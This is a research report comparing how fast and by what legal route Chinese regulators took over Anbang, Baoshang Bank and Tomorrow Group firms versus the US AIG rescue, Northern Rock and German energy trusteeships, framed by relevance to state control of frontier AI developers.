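# Speed and procedure of Chinese state takeovers compared with Western emergency seizures

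## What does it mean for a state to take control of a company, and how can speed be measured?

Governments sometimes take control of private companies in a crisis. A bank may be days from running out of cash, or suppliers may desert an oil refinery because of who owns it, and officials decide that stepping in would do less damage than leaving the firm to its owners. Methods vary widely between countries. Chinese financial regulators can put their own team in charge of a troubled firm without buying it. In 2008, Britain nationalized the mortgage bank Northern Rock under a new Act of Parliament, and the United States acquired most of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. In 2022, Germany gave a federal agency the shareholder voting rights in several Russian-owned energy companies but left the Russian parents as legal owners.

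Whether one government takes control of companies faster than another depends on which powers count as control and which events mark the start and end of the period measured.

### Four powers over a company

Ownership is legal title to a company's shares, with a claim on its profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Voting control is the power to cast the votes attached to those shares, and so to choose the directors. Day-to-day management is the power to sign contracts, move money and instruct staff. The narrowest power covers a single decision, such as a veto on selling a factory. In an ordinary company, the owners elect the directors, who hire the managers, so all four powers trace back to the owners. A government in a hurry can separate these powers and take only the ones it needs.

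American rules for screening foreign investment distinguish control from ownership. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses it. Those matters include selling the main assets, closing research facilities, approving the budget and dismissing senior managers. In one example, an investor with 7% of the voting shares controls a company because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control, because its other rights are only the usual protections for a minority shareholder. These rules were written for foreign buyers, but in government seizures too, the rights that come with a stake matter more than its size.

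| Form of control | Who owns the shares | Who casts the votes | Who runs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Managers who answer to the state |
| Takeover (*jieguan*) | The existing shareholders, at least at first | The regulator's team | The regulator's team, or firms it assigns |
| Trusteeship | The existing owner | A state agency | Managers whom the agency can replace |
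| Rescue loan with equity | The state and private shareholders | Mainly the holder of the state's stake | Managers bound by the loan's conditions |
| Special management share | Private owners, with about 1% for the state | Mainly the private owners | The existing managers, subject to a few vetoes |

Nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is the fullest form of state control. The case of Northern Rock, a British bank, shows how much more control ownership gives a state than financial support does. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a study by the National Audit Office, the British parliament's spending watchdog, reports that the Treasury supported the bank for five months before owning it, with guarantees covering up to £51 billion of its liabilities. The Bank of England was acting as lender of last resort (a central bank that lends to a firm when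 no one else will) and could block a restructuring or a dividend. But the board stayed in place and answered to the shareholders. Treasury officials kept out of the bank's search for a buyer, partly to avoid becoming a "shadow director", someone who legally counts as running a company without sitting on its board.

A takeover, *jieguan* in Chinese, is a regulator's legal power to put its own team in charge of a troubled financial firm for a limited time, without buying it. At the insurer Anbang, this team was a 31-member working group. It assumed the powers of the shareholders, the board of directors and the supervisory board, while the regulator promised that Anbang would remain private, according to *Anbang Taken Over by Insurance Regulator* (2018), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. Four months later, however, a state-run rescue fund held 98.23% of the shares and two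 state-owned companies held the rest, according to Caixin's *Anbang Now More Than 98%-Owned by Insurance Bailout Fund* (2018).

Under a German trusteeship, a state agency exercises the owner's voting rights while the owner keeps legal title. When the economics ministry imposed one on Gazprom Germania, the voting rights passed to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and other networks (BMWK, 2022). The agency could dismiss, appoint and instruct managers, and the company needed its approval to dispose of assets. The law firm Raue noted in *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* that the shareholder kept the right to profits, though the agency could limit that too.

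The US government obtained its stake in AIG through a bargain. The Federal Reserve (2008), the American central bank, authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, secured by all of AIG's assets. In return, the government was to receive a 79.9% equity interest and a veto over dividends. AIG had little room to refuse because it needed the money at once.

A special management share, or golden share, gives the state the narrowest form of control. It is a small holding, often about 1%, that carries a board seat or a veto. China's media regulator advised state groups in 2016 to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald. The social media company Weibo's *History and Corporate Structure* reports that in April 2020 a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weimeng, which holds some of Weibo's Chinese licences. The investor also received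 one of three board seats, and vetoes over certain content decisions and future financings. Weibo told its investors that it still controlled Weimeng, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the same 1% holding. Such a share does not let officials run the firm, but it gives them a director on the board before any crisis begins. Other governments also use golden shares, and Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) describes their growing use in cross-border mergers.

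Requisition is the state's compulsory use or taking of private property, usually in war or an emergency. It is hard to place on this scale because a government can requisition a building or a stock of goods without gaining any power over the company that owns it.

### When the clock starts and stops

On 16 September 2022 the German government placed Rosneft Deutschland, the local arm of a Russian oil company, under the trusteeship of the Bundesnetzagentur, which appointed a new chief executive the same day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022). Measured by the change in management, the takeover took one day. But the company's final ownership was still unsettled almost three and a half years later, in February 2026, when the ministry extended the trusteeship without a time limit, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*. The agency's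 trusteeship of Gazprom Germania lasted about eight months and ended once the federal government had become the owner, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*.

Speed can be measured over three separate intervals. The *warning period* runs from the first documented sign of crisis to the state's decision to take control. The *time to control* runs from that decision until the state can direct the company in practice. The *settlement period* runs from that point until ownership, compensation and litigation are final.

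Take an invented insurer, Calder Life, in an invented country:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | Calder's auditors refuse to sign its accounts |
| 1 December 2030 | The finance ministry decides to take control |
| 3 December 2030 | Officials replace the chief executive and control all payments |
| 3 December 2034 | The highest court rejects the shareholders' last claim |

Calder's warning period is nine months, its time to control two days and its settlement period four years. The finance minister can accurately say that the seizure took two days, but a policyholder who read about the accounts in March would call the ministry slow, and the shareholders spent four years in court. If the ministry had no suitable statute and parliament needed three weeks to pass one, that delay alone would raise the time to control from two days to 23, though the whole affair would last barely longer.

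The start of the warning period is harder to date in real cases. For AIG, GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), a study by the US Congress's auditors, found that warning signs had appeared a year before the rescue. Federal Reserve officials told the auditors that they became acutely aware of the company's condition only in September 2008, the month they lent the money. This gap is less surprising because the Federal Reserve did not directly supervise AIG. The warning period lasted a year if it starts with the first documented sign, whoever saw it, but only a couple of weeks if it starts when the Federal Reserve became acutely aware.

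Governments often don't disclose when they decided to seize a company. If a government announces a seizure and carries it out on the same day, the time to control appears to be zero, which leaves out any weeks of secret preparation. This affects the Chinese cases most, because Chinese regulators publish little about how they reach decisions.

Even the date on which a state takes control can be unclear. Anbang's regulator announced its takeover on 23 February 2018. About three weeks later, Caixin's *Anbang Assigned State Overseer* (2018) reported that the official company register now named the working group's leader as Anbang's statutory representative, the person who controls a Chinese company's operations and acts for it in dealings with outsiders. The earlier date is the better one because the working group had its powers from the first day, but a bank that checked the register before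 accepting a signature might not have recognised the leader's authority until the entry changed.

### The companies

Anbang was China's third-largest insurer, with assets of 1.97 trillion yuan, or about $310 billion according to *China's financial regulator takes over the country's third largest insurance company* (2018), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Its founder and key shareholder, Wu Xiaohui, built it by selling high-return insurance policies and spent heavily abroad, including $2 billion on New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. By early 2018, the company was struggling to repay its investors, and prosecutors had charged Wu with fundraising fraud.

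Baoshang Bank, in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, was much smaller, with assets of about 550 billion yuan (roughly $80 billion) and about 4.7 million clients. Companies in the Tomorrow Group, financier Xiao Jianhua's business empire, held 89% of it. They borrowed more than 150 billion yuan from the bank through fictitious business and did not repay it, according to the People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2021* (2021). A source who knew the bank called it "a cash machine for Tomorrow Holding" in Caixin's *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019).

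The comparison includes nine other Tomorrow Group firms, which regulators took over on one day in July 2020: four insurers, two trust companies, two securities brokers and a futures broker. Caixin's *China Seizes Multibillion-Dollar Firms Controlled by Fallen Tycoon* (2020) put their assets at nearly 1 trillion yuan. That total cannot include all of the 468 billion yuan that the trust companies managed, since the insurers alone had more than 800 billion. Sources close to the regulators told Caixin that the group had embezzled money from many of the firms. Reuters' *China's Tomorrow Holdings questions regulators' takeover of its financial institutions* (2020) reported that the group denied any of the nine was short of cash, in a statement that soon disappeared from its social media account.

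AIG, a publicly traded American insurer with customers in more than 130 countries, said in September 2008 that it had over $1 trillion in assets (*AIG Statement on $85 Billion Federal Reserve Loan*, Insurance Journal, 2008). GAO traced its trouble to two businesses. Its insurance subsidiaries lent out securities and invested the cash collateral in mortgage-backed bonds, and another unit sold credit default swaps, contracts much like insurance, on complex debt securities. As those securities lost value, AIG had to give its trading partners more and more collateral.

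Northern Rock, a publicly traded company, had grown into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with over £100 billion in assets. It depended on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, which dried up in August 2007. After news of the Bank of England's emergency loan came out, customers queued outside branches and withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days.

Gazprom Germania belonged entirely to the export arm of Russia's Gazprom, according to Enerdata's *Germany's energy regulator takes over Gazprom Germania*. It traded, transported and stored gas. PwC's *State aid* puts its share at 14% of the German supply market and 28% of the storage serving the country. In spring 2022, its ownership passed on paper to little-known Russian buyers, who ordered its liquidation before the German government had approved the purchase.

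Rosneft Deutschland and a sister company held stakes in three refineries and about 12% of Germany's oil refining capacity. After Russia invaded Ukraine, banks, insurers, suppliers and IT firms no longer wanted to deal with anything Rosneft owned, and BMWK (2022) judged that the refineries might stop working.

### Limits of the sample, and the AI developers

Most of these firms were financial companies in trouble, which made them unusually easy to seize. Financial regulators already had legal powers over them, and a bank that cannot meet tomorrow's withdrawals has little to bargain with. The German companies were in a different position, but their owners were from a hostile state during a war. None of the firms was a healthy technology company with ample cash and loyal staff.

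The Chinese cases are also not independent of one another, since Baoshang and the nine firms taken over in 2020 were all linked to Xiao. Much of what is known about them comes from the regulators who took them over, while independent auditors examined the British and American rescues. The sample includes only companies that governments seized. It omits cases where owners talked officials out of a seizure, because these have no time to control to measure, so it probably makes states look more decisive than they are.

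These gaps matter because this report is mainly interested in frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of a developer's value lies in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer also needs compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, which it may rent from another company. A government could therefore own every share in a developer and still lack practical control if someone else had a copy of the weights or owned the data centre.

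In a rapid takeoff, years of AI progress would happen in months or less. A ministry that took nine months to decide, as Calder's did, might then face a far more capable system than the one that first alarmed it.

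## How did Chinese regulators take over Anbang, Baoshang Bank and the Tomorrow Group's firms?

Chinese regulators announced each takeover on the day it began: 23 February 2018 for Anbang, 24 May 2019 for Baoshang Bank and 17 July 2020 for the nine other Tomorrow Group firms. No court approved the takeovers beforehand, and no shareholders voted on them. But the authorities had been dealing with Anbang's problems for about eight months before its takeover, and with the Tomorrow Group's for much longer. They had already detained the two men who controlled the companies.

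### The takeover statutes

The regulators did not need new legislation. China's Insurance Law and Commercial Banking Law each have about five articles on takeovers, and the two sets are very similar.

| | Insurance Law | Commercial Banking Law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The insurer's solvency is seriously inadequate, or it has broken the law and harmed the public interest in a way that seriously endangers its solvency or may do so (Article 144) | The bank has suffered a credit crisis, or may suffer one, that seriously affects its depositors (Article 64) |
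| Decision-maker | The national insurance regulator (Article 144) | The national banking regulator (Articles 64 and 65) |
| Required announcement | Who is in the working group and what measures it will take (Article 145) | The bank's name, the reasons, the working group and the term (Article 65) |
| Powers | Whatever measures the regulator sets for the case (Article 145) | The working group runs and manages the bank from the first day (Article 66) |
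| Time limit | Two years, including any extension (Article 146) | Two years, including any extension (Article 67) |
| Ways out | Recovery, or an application to a court for reorganisation or liquidation (Articles 147 and 148) | End of the term, recovery, merger or bankruptcy (Article 68) |

Under both statutes, the regulator can act before a firm has failed. It can take over a bank that has not missed a payment if a credit crisis is likely. The first insurance trigger is easier to meet than insolvency, although Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised it as insolvency. An insurer can own more than it owes and still hold far less capital than its regulator requires.

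The regulator also decides whether the trigger is met, and then appoints the people who take charge. Neither procedure requires a judge's authorisation or the shareholders' consent. A court becomes involved at the end, if the firm goes bankrupt (leaving aside whether owners can challenge the takeover in court afterwards). A takeover leaves the firm's debts and contracts unchanged, so creditors cannot treat it as a default.

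Other statutes covered some of the Tomorrow Group's firms. The Banking Supervision Law applies to trust companies as well as banks, and the Securities Law gives the securities regulator a similar power over brokers.

Legislators have been working for years on a Financial Stability Law, which deals with how agencies should handle failing financial firms. The draft had its second reading in June 2024, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) article *金融法草案首次审议，金融法治建设迈出关键一步*. Most bills need three readings. In late November 2026 the central bank was still pushing for the law's passage, the Legal Daily (法治日报) reported in *中国人民银行发布《中国金融稳定报告（2026）》* (2026).

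The two takeover statutes, the Insurance Law and the Commercial Banking Law, are also under revision. Pan Gongsheng, the central bank's governor, told legislators on 3 November 2026 that this work was speeding up, according to the text in *国务院重磅发布！巩固完善资本市场稳市机制* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界. Three days later, the legislature amended fifteen laws in one decision. *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕 表决通过检察公益诉讼法、反跨境腐败法等* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), names only one of the fifteen, on emergency response, so the decision may have included a small change to the takeover articles.

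Two other bills are further along. A revised Banking Supervision Law had its second reading on 25 August 2026. The new draft has a separate chapter on handling failing banks, which divides the work between central and local government and strengthens the available measures, according to 张's Xinhua report *人大常委会丨我国修改银行业监督管理法拟加强消费者权益保护* (2026). A general Financial Law reached its second reading in November, according to Xinhua's *China's draft financial law seeks to strengthen protection for consumers, investors* (2026).

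Regulators have continued to take over firms while these bills progress slowly. Pan's report mentioned a further takeover, of Zhongbang Bank, at some point after October 2025.

### Anbang, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, Caixin published an article that called the insurer Anbang's ownership structure "opaque", and the two then quarrelled in public, Fortune (2017) reported. That year, the insurance regulator barred Anbang's life insurance arm from offering new products for three months and ordered it to stop selling universal life policies. These high-return products, which combine a death benefit with an investment, had driven Anbang's growth. The life arm's premium income rose from 1.37 billion yuan in 2013 to 52.9 billion in 2014, so the order sharply reduced its revenue, according to Caixin.

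In June 2017 the regulator sent working groups into Anbang to carry out checks and supervise operations, according to its takeover announcement, which Xinhua reported. The authorities detained Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, the same month, according to the Yicai report *China Takes Control of Anbang Insurance to Curtail M&A Deals* (Tang, 2018). Anbang said only that Wu could not perform his duties for "personal reasons" and had authorised other executives to take them on.

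For the next eight months, Anbang kept its shareholders and its board, while officials supervised it from inside. It sold shares in several large Chinese banks. The working groups found breaches of the law, according to China Banking News's summary of the regulator's statement.

On 23 February 2018 the regulator announced that it was taking over Anbang for one year, effective immediately. It relied on the second trigger in the Insurance Law, arguing that Anbang's illegal practices "may seriously threaten the solvency of the company". It did not claim that Anbang had already run short of capital, and it described the company's operations as stable.

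The new working group's members came from five agencies: the insurance, banking and securities regulators, the central bank, and the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which oversees the movement of money across China's borders. (Tang leaves out the securities regulator.) Anbang owned insurers in the Netherlands and South Korea, an American hotel company, and stakes in listed Chinese banks and property firms, so each of the five agencies was responsible for some part of its business.

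The shareholders could not vote on the takeover because their powers passed to the working group at once. The regulator also did not wait for a verdict in the criminal case against Wu, which prosecutors had only recently sent to a Shanghai court. The court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

In February 2019 the regulator extended its takeover of Anbang for a second year, according to Reuters' *China Regulator to Retain Control of Anbang Insurance Group Until Next Year*. That June, a new company called Dajia Insurance Group was formed with 20.4 billion yuan in registered capital to take over Anbang's main operations, according to Bloomberg's *China Forms New Insurance Group to Assume Anbang Assets* (2019). On 11 July the regulator said that Dajia would receive several of Anbang's subsidiaries, and Dajia's logo replaced Anbang's on the Beijing headquarters, according to Caixin's *Watchdog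 Hands Anbang Units to New Insurance Firm* (2019). The takeover ended on 22 February 2020, when it reached the legal limit of two years.

### Baoshang Bank, 2017 to 2021

Regulators took over Baoshang much later in its decline. In December 2015 the bank had told investors that only 1.6% of its loans were bad and that it had enough capital. In May 2017, a task force looking into the Tomorrow Group found that the group had been draining the bank since 2005 and was paying neither interest nor principal on its loans. These details come from an account by Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who later led the takeover, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*.

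Zhou partly blamed local supervisors for the late discovery. Some officials at the banking regulator's Inner Mongolia branch took bribes, intervened in the bank's appointments and contracts, or borrowed large sums from it through companies they controlled. An anti-corruption campaign later brought down at least six financial regulators in the region, according to Caixin's *Cover Story* (2020).

By the time the task force reported these losses, the financier Xiao Jianhua was no longer running the Tomorrow Group. The authorities had placed him under investigation in January 2017. Over the next two years, the banking regulator met quietly with Baoshang and gave it monthly guidance on keeping enough cash available. Two people with direct knowledge told the Reuters reporters Chen, Leng and Woo about these meetings. The sources also said the regulator did not intend to make other banks take losses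 on their loans to Baoshang.

Officials and the Tomorrow Group also looked for a buyer for Baoshang Bank. In June 2018 the group tried to sell about half of its stake to a company owned by the city of Shenzhen for more than 18 billion yuan. The deal fell through, as did talks with the Baotou government and with a state-owned asset manager, according to Caixin's *Chinese Government Takes Over Bank Linked to Fallen Tycoon* (2019). On 23 May 2019 the bank tried to raise 1.5 billion yuan by selling short-term debt to other financial institutions but found buyers for only 550 million, according to Caixin's *Central Bank Urges Calm After Taking Control of Baoshang Bank* (2019).

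The central bank and the banking and insurance regulator, formed by a merger of two agencies in 2018, announced the takeover the next day. Their notice, which the brokerage Futu reposted, cited the Banking Supervision Law and the Commercial Banking Law. They gave "serious credit risk" as the reason, which is close to the wording of the statutory trigger. This was the first direct takeover of a commercial bank in more than 20 years.

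Zhou led the working group, with Li Guorong of the banking regulator as deputy. Li had already overseen the restructuring of a bank that belonged to Anbang. The working group exercised full management powers from 24 May and entrusted the bank's business to China Construction Bank, one of the country's largest state-owned banks, according to *中国・包商銀行に対する公的管理実施について*, a briefing from a Japanese research institute (岡嵜, 2019). This meant the officials did not have to find their own staff to run the bank.

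It is less clear who made the decision. The Commercial Banking Law gave that power to the banking regulator, and the notice attributed the decision to it. But Chen and colleagues' two sources said that the central bank had driven the takeover and that it surprised the banking regulator itself, with one describing it as coming "totally out of the blue". Both accounts could be true if the central bank, or leaders above it, decided first and the regulator then issued the formal decision. That would have been quick, but would have bypassed the officials who had been advising the bank for two years.

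The takeover alarmed other lenders. The central bank put a net 430 billion yuan into the money markets the following week and told investors on 2 June that it had no plan "as yet" to take over other institutions.

Finding a permanent solution took longer. In June 2019, the working group hired outside firms to examine Baoshang's assets and debts, and the firms confirmed that the bank was deeply insolvent. The restructuring formally started in September, but no private investors wanted to join. China's five biggest banks also showed little interest in a majority stake, according to Chen and colleagues. Officials instead created a new bank, Mengshang, which opened on 30 April 2020 and took over the business in Inner Mongolia. Huishang Bank, from Anhui province, took over four branches in other regions.

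The central bank extended the takeover of Baoshang by six months, citing the pandemic. In August 2020 it said that what remained of the bank would file for bankruptcy, according to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020). Baoshang had been declared bankrupt by July 2021. The original shareholders' equity and the claims of unprotected creditors were to go into the liquidation.

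### Nine firms on one day

On Friday 17 July 2020, two regulators took over nine firms. The banking and insurance regulator took the insurers Huaxia Life, Tianan Life, Tianan Property and E An, and the trust companies New Times Trust and New China Trust. It said it was protecting policyholders, customers and the public interest. The securities regulator took the brokers Guosheng Securities and New Times Securities, along with Guosheng Futures. It accused all three of failing to disclose accurately who owned them and of poor corporate governance.

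As at Baoshang, the regulators brought in other companies to do much of the work at the Tomorrow Group's firms. The banking and insurance regulator assigned six institutions to the firms' daily operations, including the insurer PICC Property and Casualty and the trust company Citic Trust. The securities regulator appointed four more, according to Caixin. The ten custodians were in the same lines of business as the firms they were to run, and the state controlled several of them. Without them, regulators would have had to find managers for nine companies in five financial businesses on the same day.

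The regulators had first tried to make the Tomorrow Group clean up its own finances. After Xiao's detention, they ordered it to sell risky assets and recover the money it had taken from financial firms. It sold several banks and brokers, some of them to state-owned companies. But new debts kept emerging, and officials worried that the group was moving assets between subsidiaries to buy time, people with knowledge of the matter told Caixin. One official said the nine firms had to be taken over together because "they are all interconnected". Taking them over one at a time would have given the group a chance to move money out of the rest.

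Tomorrow Group (2020) gave a very different account in a statement on the day of the takeover. It said the authorities had sent investigation teams into the firms over the previous three and a half years, and that this supervision had "effectively deprived" the firms of control over their operations. It also said the firms could not expand and employees could not come and go freely. In the group's view, the regulators had created the conditions they then used to justify the takeover.

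The group also claimed that private solutions were close. It said it had filed a restructuring plan for Huaxia Life with the regulator in October 2019 and received no reply, and that the authorities had agreed to a plan for Tianan Life only the week before the takeover. The group also said that New Times Trust had never defaulted on its investors, and that regulators had repeatedly refused to let it use about two billion yuan of its own money to repay them.

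The group had a strong interest in blaming the regulators, and its claims about the unanswered plans are hard to check. Its argument is weak for Baoshang, at least, because Zhou dates the missing money to 2005, long before the investigators arrived. The case for the other nine takeovers relies more on what unnamed officials told Caixin. The group's description of the supervision is more credible than its explanation of the losses, because the insurance regulator publicly confirmed supervising Anbang in a similar way.

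In July 2021 the regulators extended all nine takeovers by a year. The six overseen by the banking and insurance regulator were to last until 16 July 2022, again using the full two years, according to Caixin's *China Extends Takeover of Nine Tomorrow Holding Units* (2021). A new company that took on Tianan Property's insurance business was not set up until January 2024, and the old company was expected to go through bankruptcy. In September 2025 the old company announced that it could not repay a bond, according to *保险公司次级债未能如期兑付，投资人需提高风险意识* (2025), a note from 标普信用评级（中国）, the Chinese arm of the credit rating agency S&P. The legal limit applies to the working group's time in charge, and the settlement period can last much longer.

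### Detaining the owner first

In all three cases, the authorities detained the controlling owner before they took over the company. Wu disappeared eight months before the Anbang takeover. Xiao had left for Hong Kong to avoid an anti-corruption campaign, but he was back in mainland China and under investigation 28 months before the Baoshang takeover and three and a half years before the takeover of the nine Tomorrow Group firms.

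The takeover statutes do not let financial regulators detain anyone, but criminal and anti-corruption investigators have separate powers to do so. The state can therefore remove an owner without deciding what to do with the company. The authorities never disclosed details of the investigation into Xiao, and Anbang's customers learned of the charges against Wu only on the day of the takeover.

An owner in custody cannot easily move money, rally other shareholders or negotiate with politicians, which matters especially when ownership is hidden. The Tomorrow Group held its 89% of Baoshang through 35 shareholders, according to Zhou's account in Pekingnology, and borrowed from the bank through 209 shell companies. Whoever directed that network could have emptied its accounts before officials traced them.

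Xiao's detention did not give the state control of his firms, however. Li Zhenxi, Baoshang's chairman, spent some time abroad after the detention, then returned to cooperate with investigators. Zhou reported that Li had run the bank almost alone for a long time before the takeover. Investigators opened a case against Li only in November 2019, six months after the working group arrived. The Tomorrow Group also kept operating without its founder and could still move assets between its companies in 2020.

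Removing an owner can also make a company's finances worse. Chen and colleagues dated Baoshang's problems from the 2017 crackdown on Xiao, and a regulatory official told Caixin that companies linked to the group had repaid the bank nothing since then. But according to Zhou, the group had never serviced its debts properly. The crackdown may have made it harder for the group to find new money to cover old losses, without causing those losses.

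### How long the takeovers took

| Company | First sign of crisis | Evidence for that date | Takeover began | Warning period | Time to control, from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | June 2017, when working groups arrived | The regulator's statement | 23 February 2018 | About 8 months | Less than a day |
| Baoshang Bank | May 2017, when a task force found the missing money | Zhou's published account | 24 May 2019 | About 24 months | Less than a day |
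| The nine firms | January 2017, when Xiao came under investigation | Caixin's reporting; the Tomorrow Group confirms that Xiao returned in early 2017 | 17 July 2020 | About 42 months | Less than a day |

The dates in the fourth column come from the regulators' announcements. The start of each warning period depends on which event is counted as the first warning. Anbang's period lengthens to about ten months if it starts with Caixin's April 2017 article, and Baoshang's lengthens to about 28 months if it starts with Xiao's detention. The figure for the nine firms is the least certain, because no regulator has published when it first found trouble at each of them. If their warning period started only with the takeover of Baoshang, which showed how the group treated the banks it owned, it lasted about 14 months.

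Some of the other dates come only from press reports. Yicai gave no source for the month of Wu's detention, although a statement Anbang issued that June is consistent with it. The monthly guidance to Baoshang is known only from unnamed sources cited by Reuters, and the failed sales only from unnamed sources cited by Caixin.

The time to control is less certain than it looks in the table, because the regulators have not disclosed when they decided to take over any of these firms. Choosing a working group from five agencies, or matching ten custodians to nine companies, must have taken some preparation, so the true figure could be days or weeks. If the authorities did agree to a plan for Tianan Life a week before taking it over, either they decided on the takeover within a few days or some officials were still negotiating while others prepared it.

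The figure could also be misleading in the other direction. Officials had been inside Anbang for eight months when its takeover began, and they already knew its managers and accounts. If the Tomorrow Group's complaint about its own firms was accurate, regulators could block the firms' business decisions long before July 2020, when they gained the legal authority to make those decisions themselves.

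## How did AIG and Northern Rock come under state control?

Chinese regulators took over Anbang and Baoshang under laws already in force. In 2008, the United States had no such law that covered AIG, and Britain had none that covered Northern Rock. The American government relied on the consent of AIG's board, which accepted its offer within hours because the alternative was bankruptcy. The British government first tried to find a buyer for Northern Rock, then passed a law that allowed it to take over the bank.

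### The offer to AIG

On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed between $13 billion and $18 billion. Over the weekend the estimate rose to $45 billion and then to more than $75 billion, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's 2017 ruling in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, a lawsuit by one of AIG's largest shareholders. On Monday morning the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, which made private funding even harder to find.

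Officials had repeatedly told AIG to look for private funding. On Monday, the New York Fed asked several banks to organise a loan. They worked through the night on a $75 billion package that would have given the lenders 79.9% of AIG's equity and a claim on all its assets, but decided that lending was too risky even on those terms. These details come from the *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which the US Department of Justice filed in the same lawsuit.

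The three main credit-rating agencies downgraded AIG that evening, so it immediately owed more money under its credit default swaps. On Tuesday morning its shares opened at $1.85, more than 60% below Monday's close, and soon fell to $1.25. AIG now estimated that it needed $93 billion and expected to run out of money on Wednesday.

On Tuesday afternoon, 16 September, the New York Fed took draft terms to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which had to authorise any loan. The governors unanimously approved lending up to $85 billion. The Federal Reserve announced that night that they had concluded a disorderly failure of AIG could weaken already fragile markets and raise borrowing costs.

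The loan was to last 24 months. AIG would pay 8.5 percentage points above three-month Libor, a benchmark rate for lending between banks, for a total of about 12% a year. Its collateral included the shares of nearly all its regulated subsidiaries, and the Federal Reserve expected it to repay the loan by selling businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Reserve Statement on $85 Billion AIG Loan Plan* (2008). The government would also receive the 79.9% stake.

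AIG's 12 directors met that evening. Robert Willumstad, the chief executive, told them that the Treasury Secretary had made his departure a condition of the loan. The board took legal advice on whether to choose the loan or bankruptcy, then voted 11 to 1 to accept the loan. The minutes record the board's view that the loan was better than bankruptcy "despite the unfavorable terms". The New York Fed then advanced $14 billion for AIG's immediate needs, and a new chief executive replaced Willumstad.

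A central question in the lawsuit was how freely AIG's board had agreed. The shareholder alleged that the government had tried to "steal the business". The government's lawyers stressed that neither the New York Fed nor the governors could force AIG to accept the offer. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, testified that if the board had refused, the government would have offered nothing more and AIG would presumably have gone bankrupt. The lawyers also noted that the private banks had asked for the same 79.9% stake, and that AIG itself expected any rescuer to demand some equity.

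The private banks' draft is good evidence that the equity demand was not unusually harsh for a lender taking that risk. It is weaker evidence of a market price, because those banks never made the loan. AIG's directors could legally refuse, and one voted no. But they had only one offer, one evening to consider it and about a day's cash, so the government didn't need the power to compel them.

### Why the rescue was a loan and not a seizure

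The Federal Reserve acted under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008, this section let the governors authorise a regional Reserve Bank to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The borrower had to pay interest and secure the loan to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction. The governors could attach limits and restrictions.

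Section 13(3) is a power to lend. Unlike the Chinese takeover statutes and the later British Act, it does not transfer a company's shares to the state or let officials dismiss its managers. Every power the government gained over AIG came from conditions the company accepted. State and foreign regulators could seize AIG's insurance subsidiaries if the parent went bankrupt, but the federal government saw that as a risk to its collateral.

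The New York Fed's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008), issued two weeks later, still described the rescue as a secured loan and presented the equity as one of the features that protected and compensated taxpayers. The Justice Department gave three reasons for demanding equity. The loan was the largest a Reserve Bank had ever made to a private borrower, and officials wanted a return that matched the risk. They also worried that terms easier than private lenders offered would encourage other troubled companies to turn to the government first. And they wanted to limit the windfall to AIG's shareholders, since thousands of other companies had gone bankrupt without help.

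The AIG loan is the only section 13(3) loan that has given the government equity, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. AIG shareholders argued in court that the section did not allow the government to take equity.

The government received no shares on the night of the rescue. The draft the governors approved described the stake as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, often at a very low price. The terms AIG's board accepted left the form of the stake open. Officials then chose convertible preferred stock, which the holder can exchange for ordinary shares, and gave it equivalent voting rights. AIG's board unanimously accepted a full credit agreement on 21 September, and the company entered into it the next day. The stated price of the stake was $500,000 plus the commitment to lend.

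AIG issued the preferred stock in 2009 and placed it in a trust for the benefit of the US Treasury. Converting it into ordinary shares was harder because AIG's charter allowed only five billion, and about three billion were already in issue. That left two billion to issue, but the government would have needed nearly 12 billion to hold 79.9% alongside the existing shareholders.

In June 2009, AIG's ordinary shareholders rejected a proposal to authorise more shares. But shareholders approved a reverse split, which combined every 20 existing shares into one. The company said its main aim was to raise its share price and stay on the New York Stock Exchange, which required at least $1 a share. The split also reduced the existing shares to about 150 million but left the limit on authorised shares at five billion, which made ample room for the government's stake. In 2011 the government exchanged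 its preferred stock for more than 562 million ordinary shares, and by December 2012 it had sold them all. Federal support for AIG peaked at about $182 billion, far more than the first loan.

### Northern Rock and the search for a buyer

Northern Rock warned the Financial Services Authority, Britain's bank regulator at the time, about its funding problems on 13 August 2007. On 3 September the regulator, the Treasury and the Bank of England agreed in principle to support it, according to the High Court of Justice's *SRM Global Master Fund Lp & Ors, R. (On the Applications of)* (2009), a ruling on former shareholders' challenge to their compensation terms. The BBC broke the news on 13 September, before any official announcement, and the run on the bank began the next day. On 17 September the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, promised to guarantee existing deposits.

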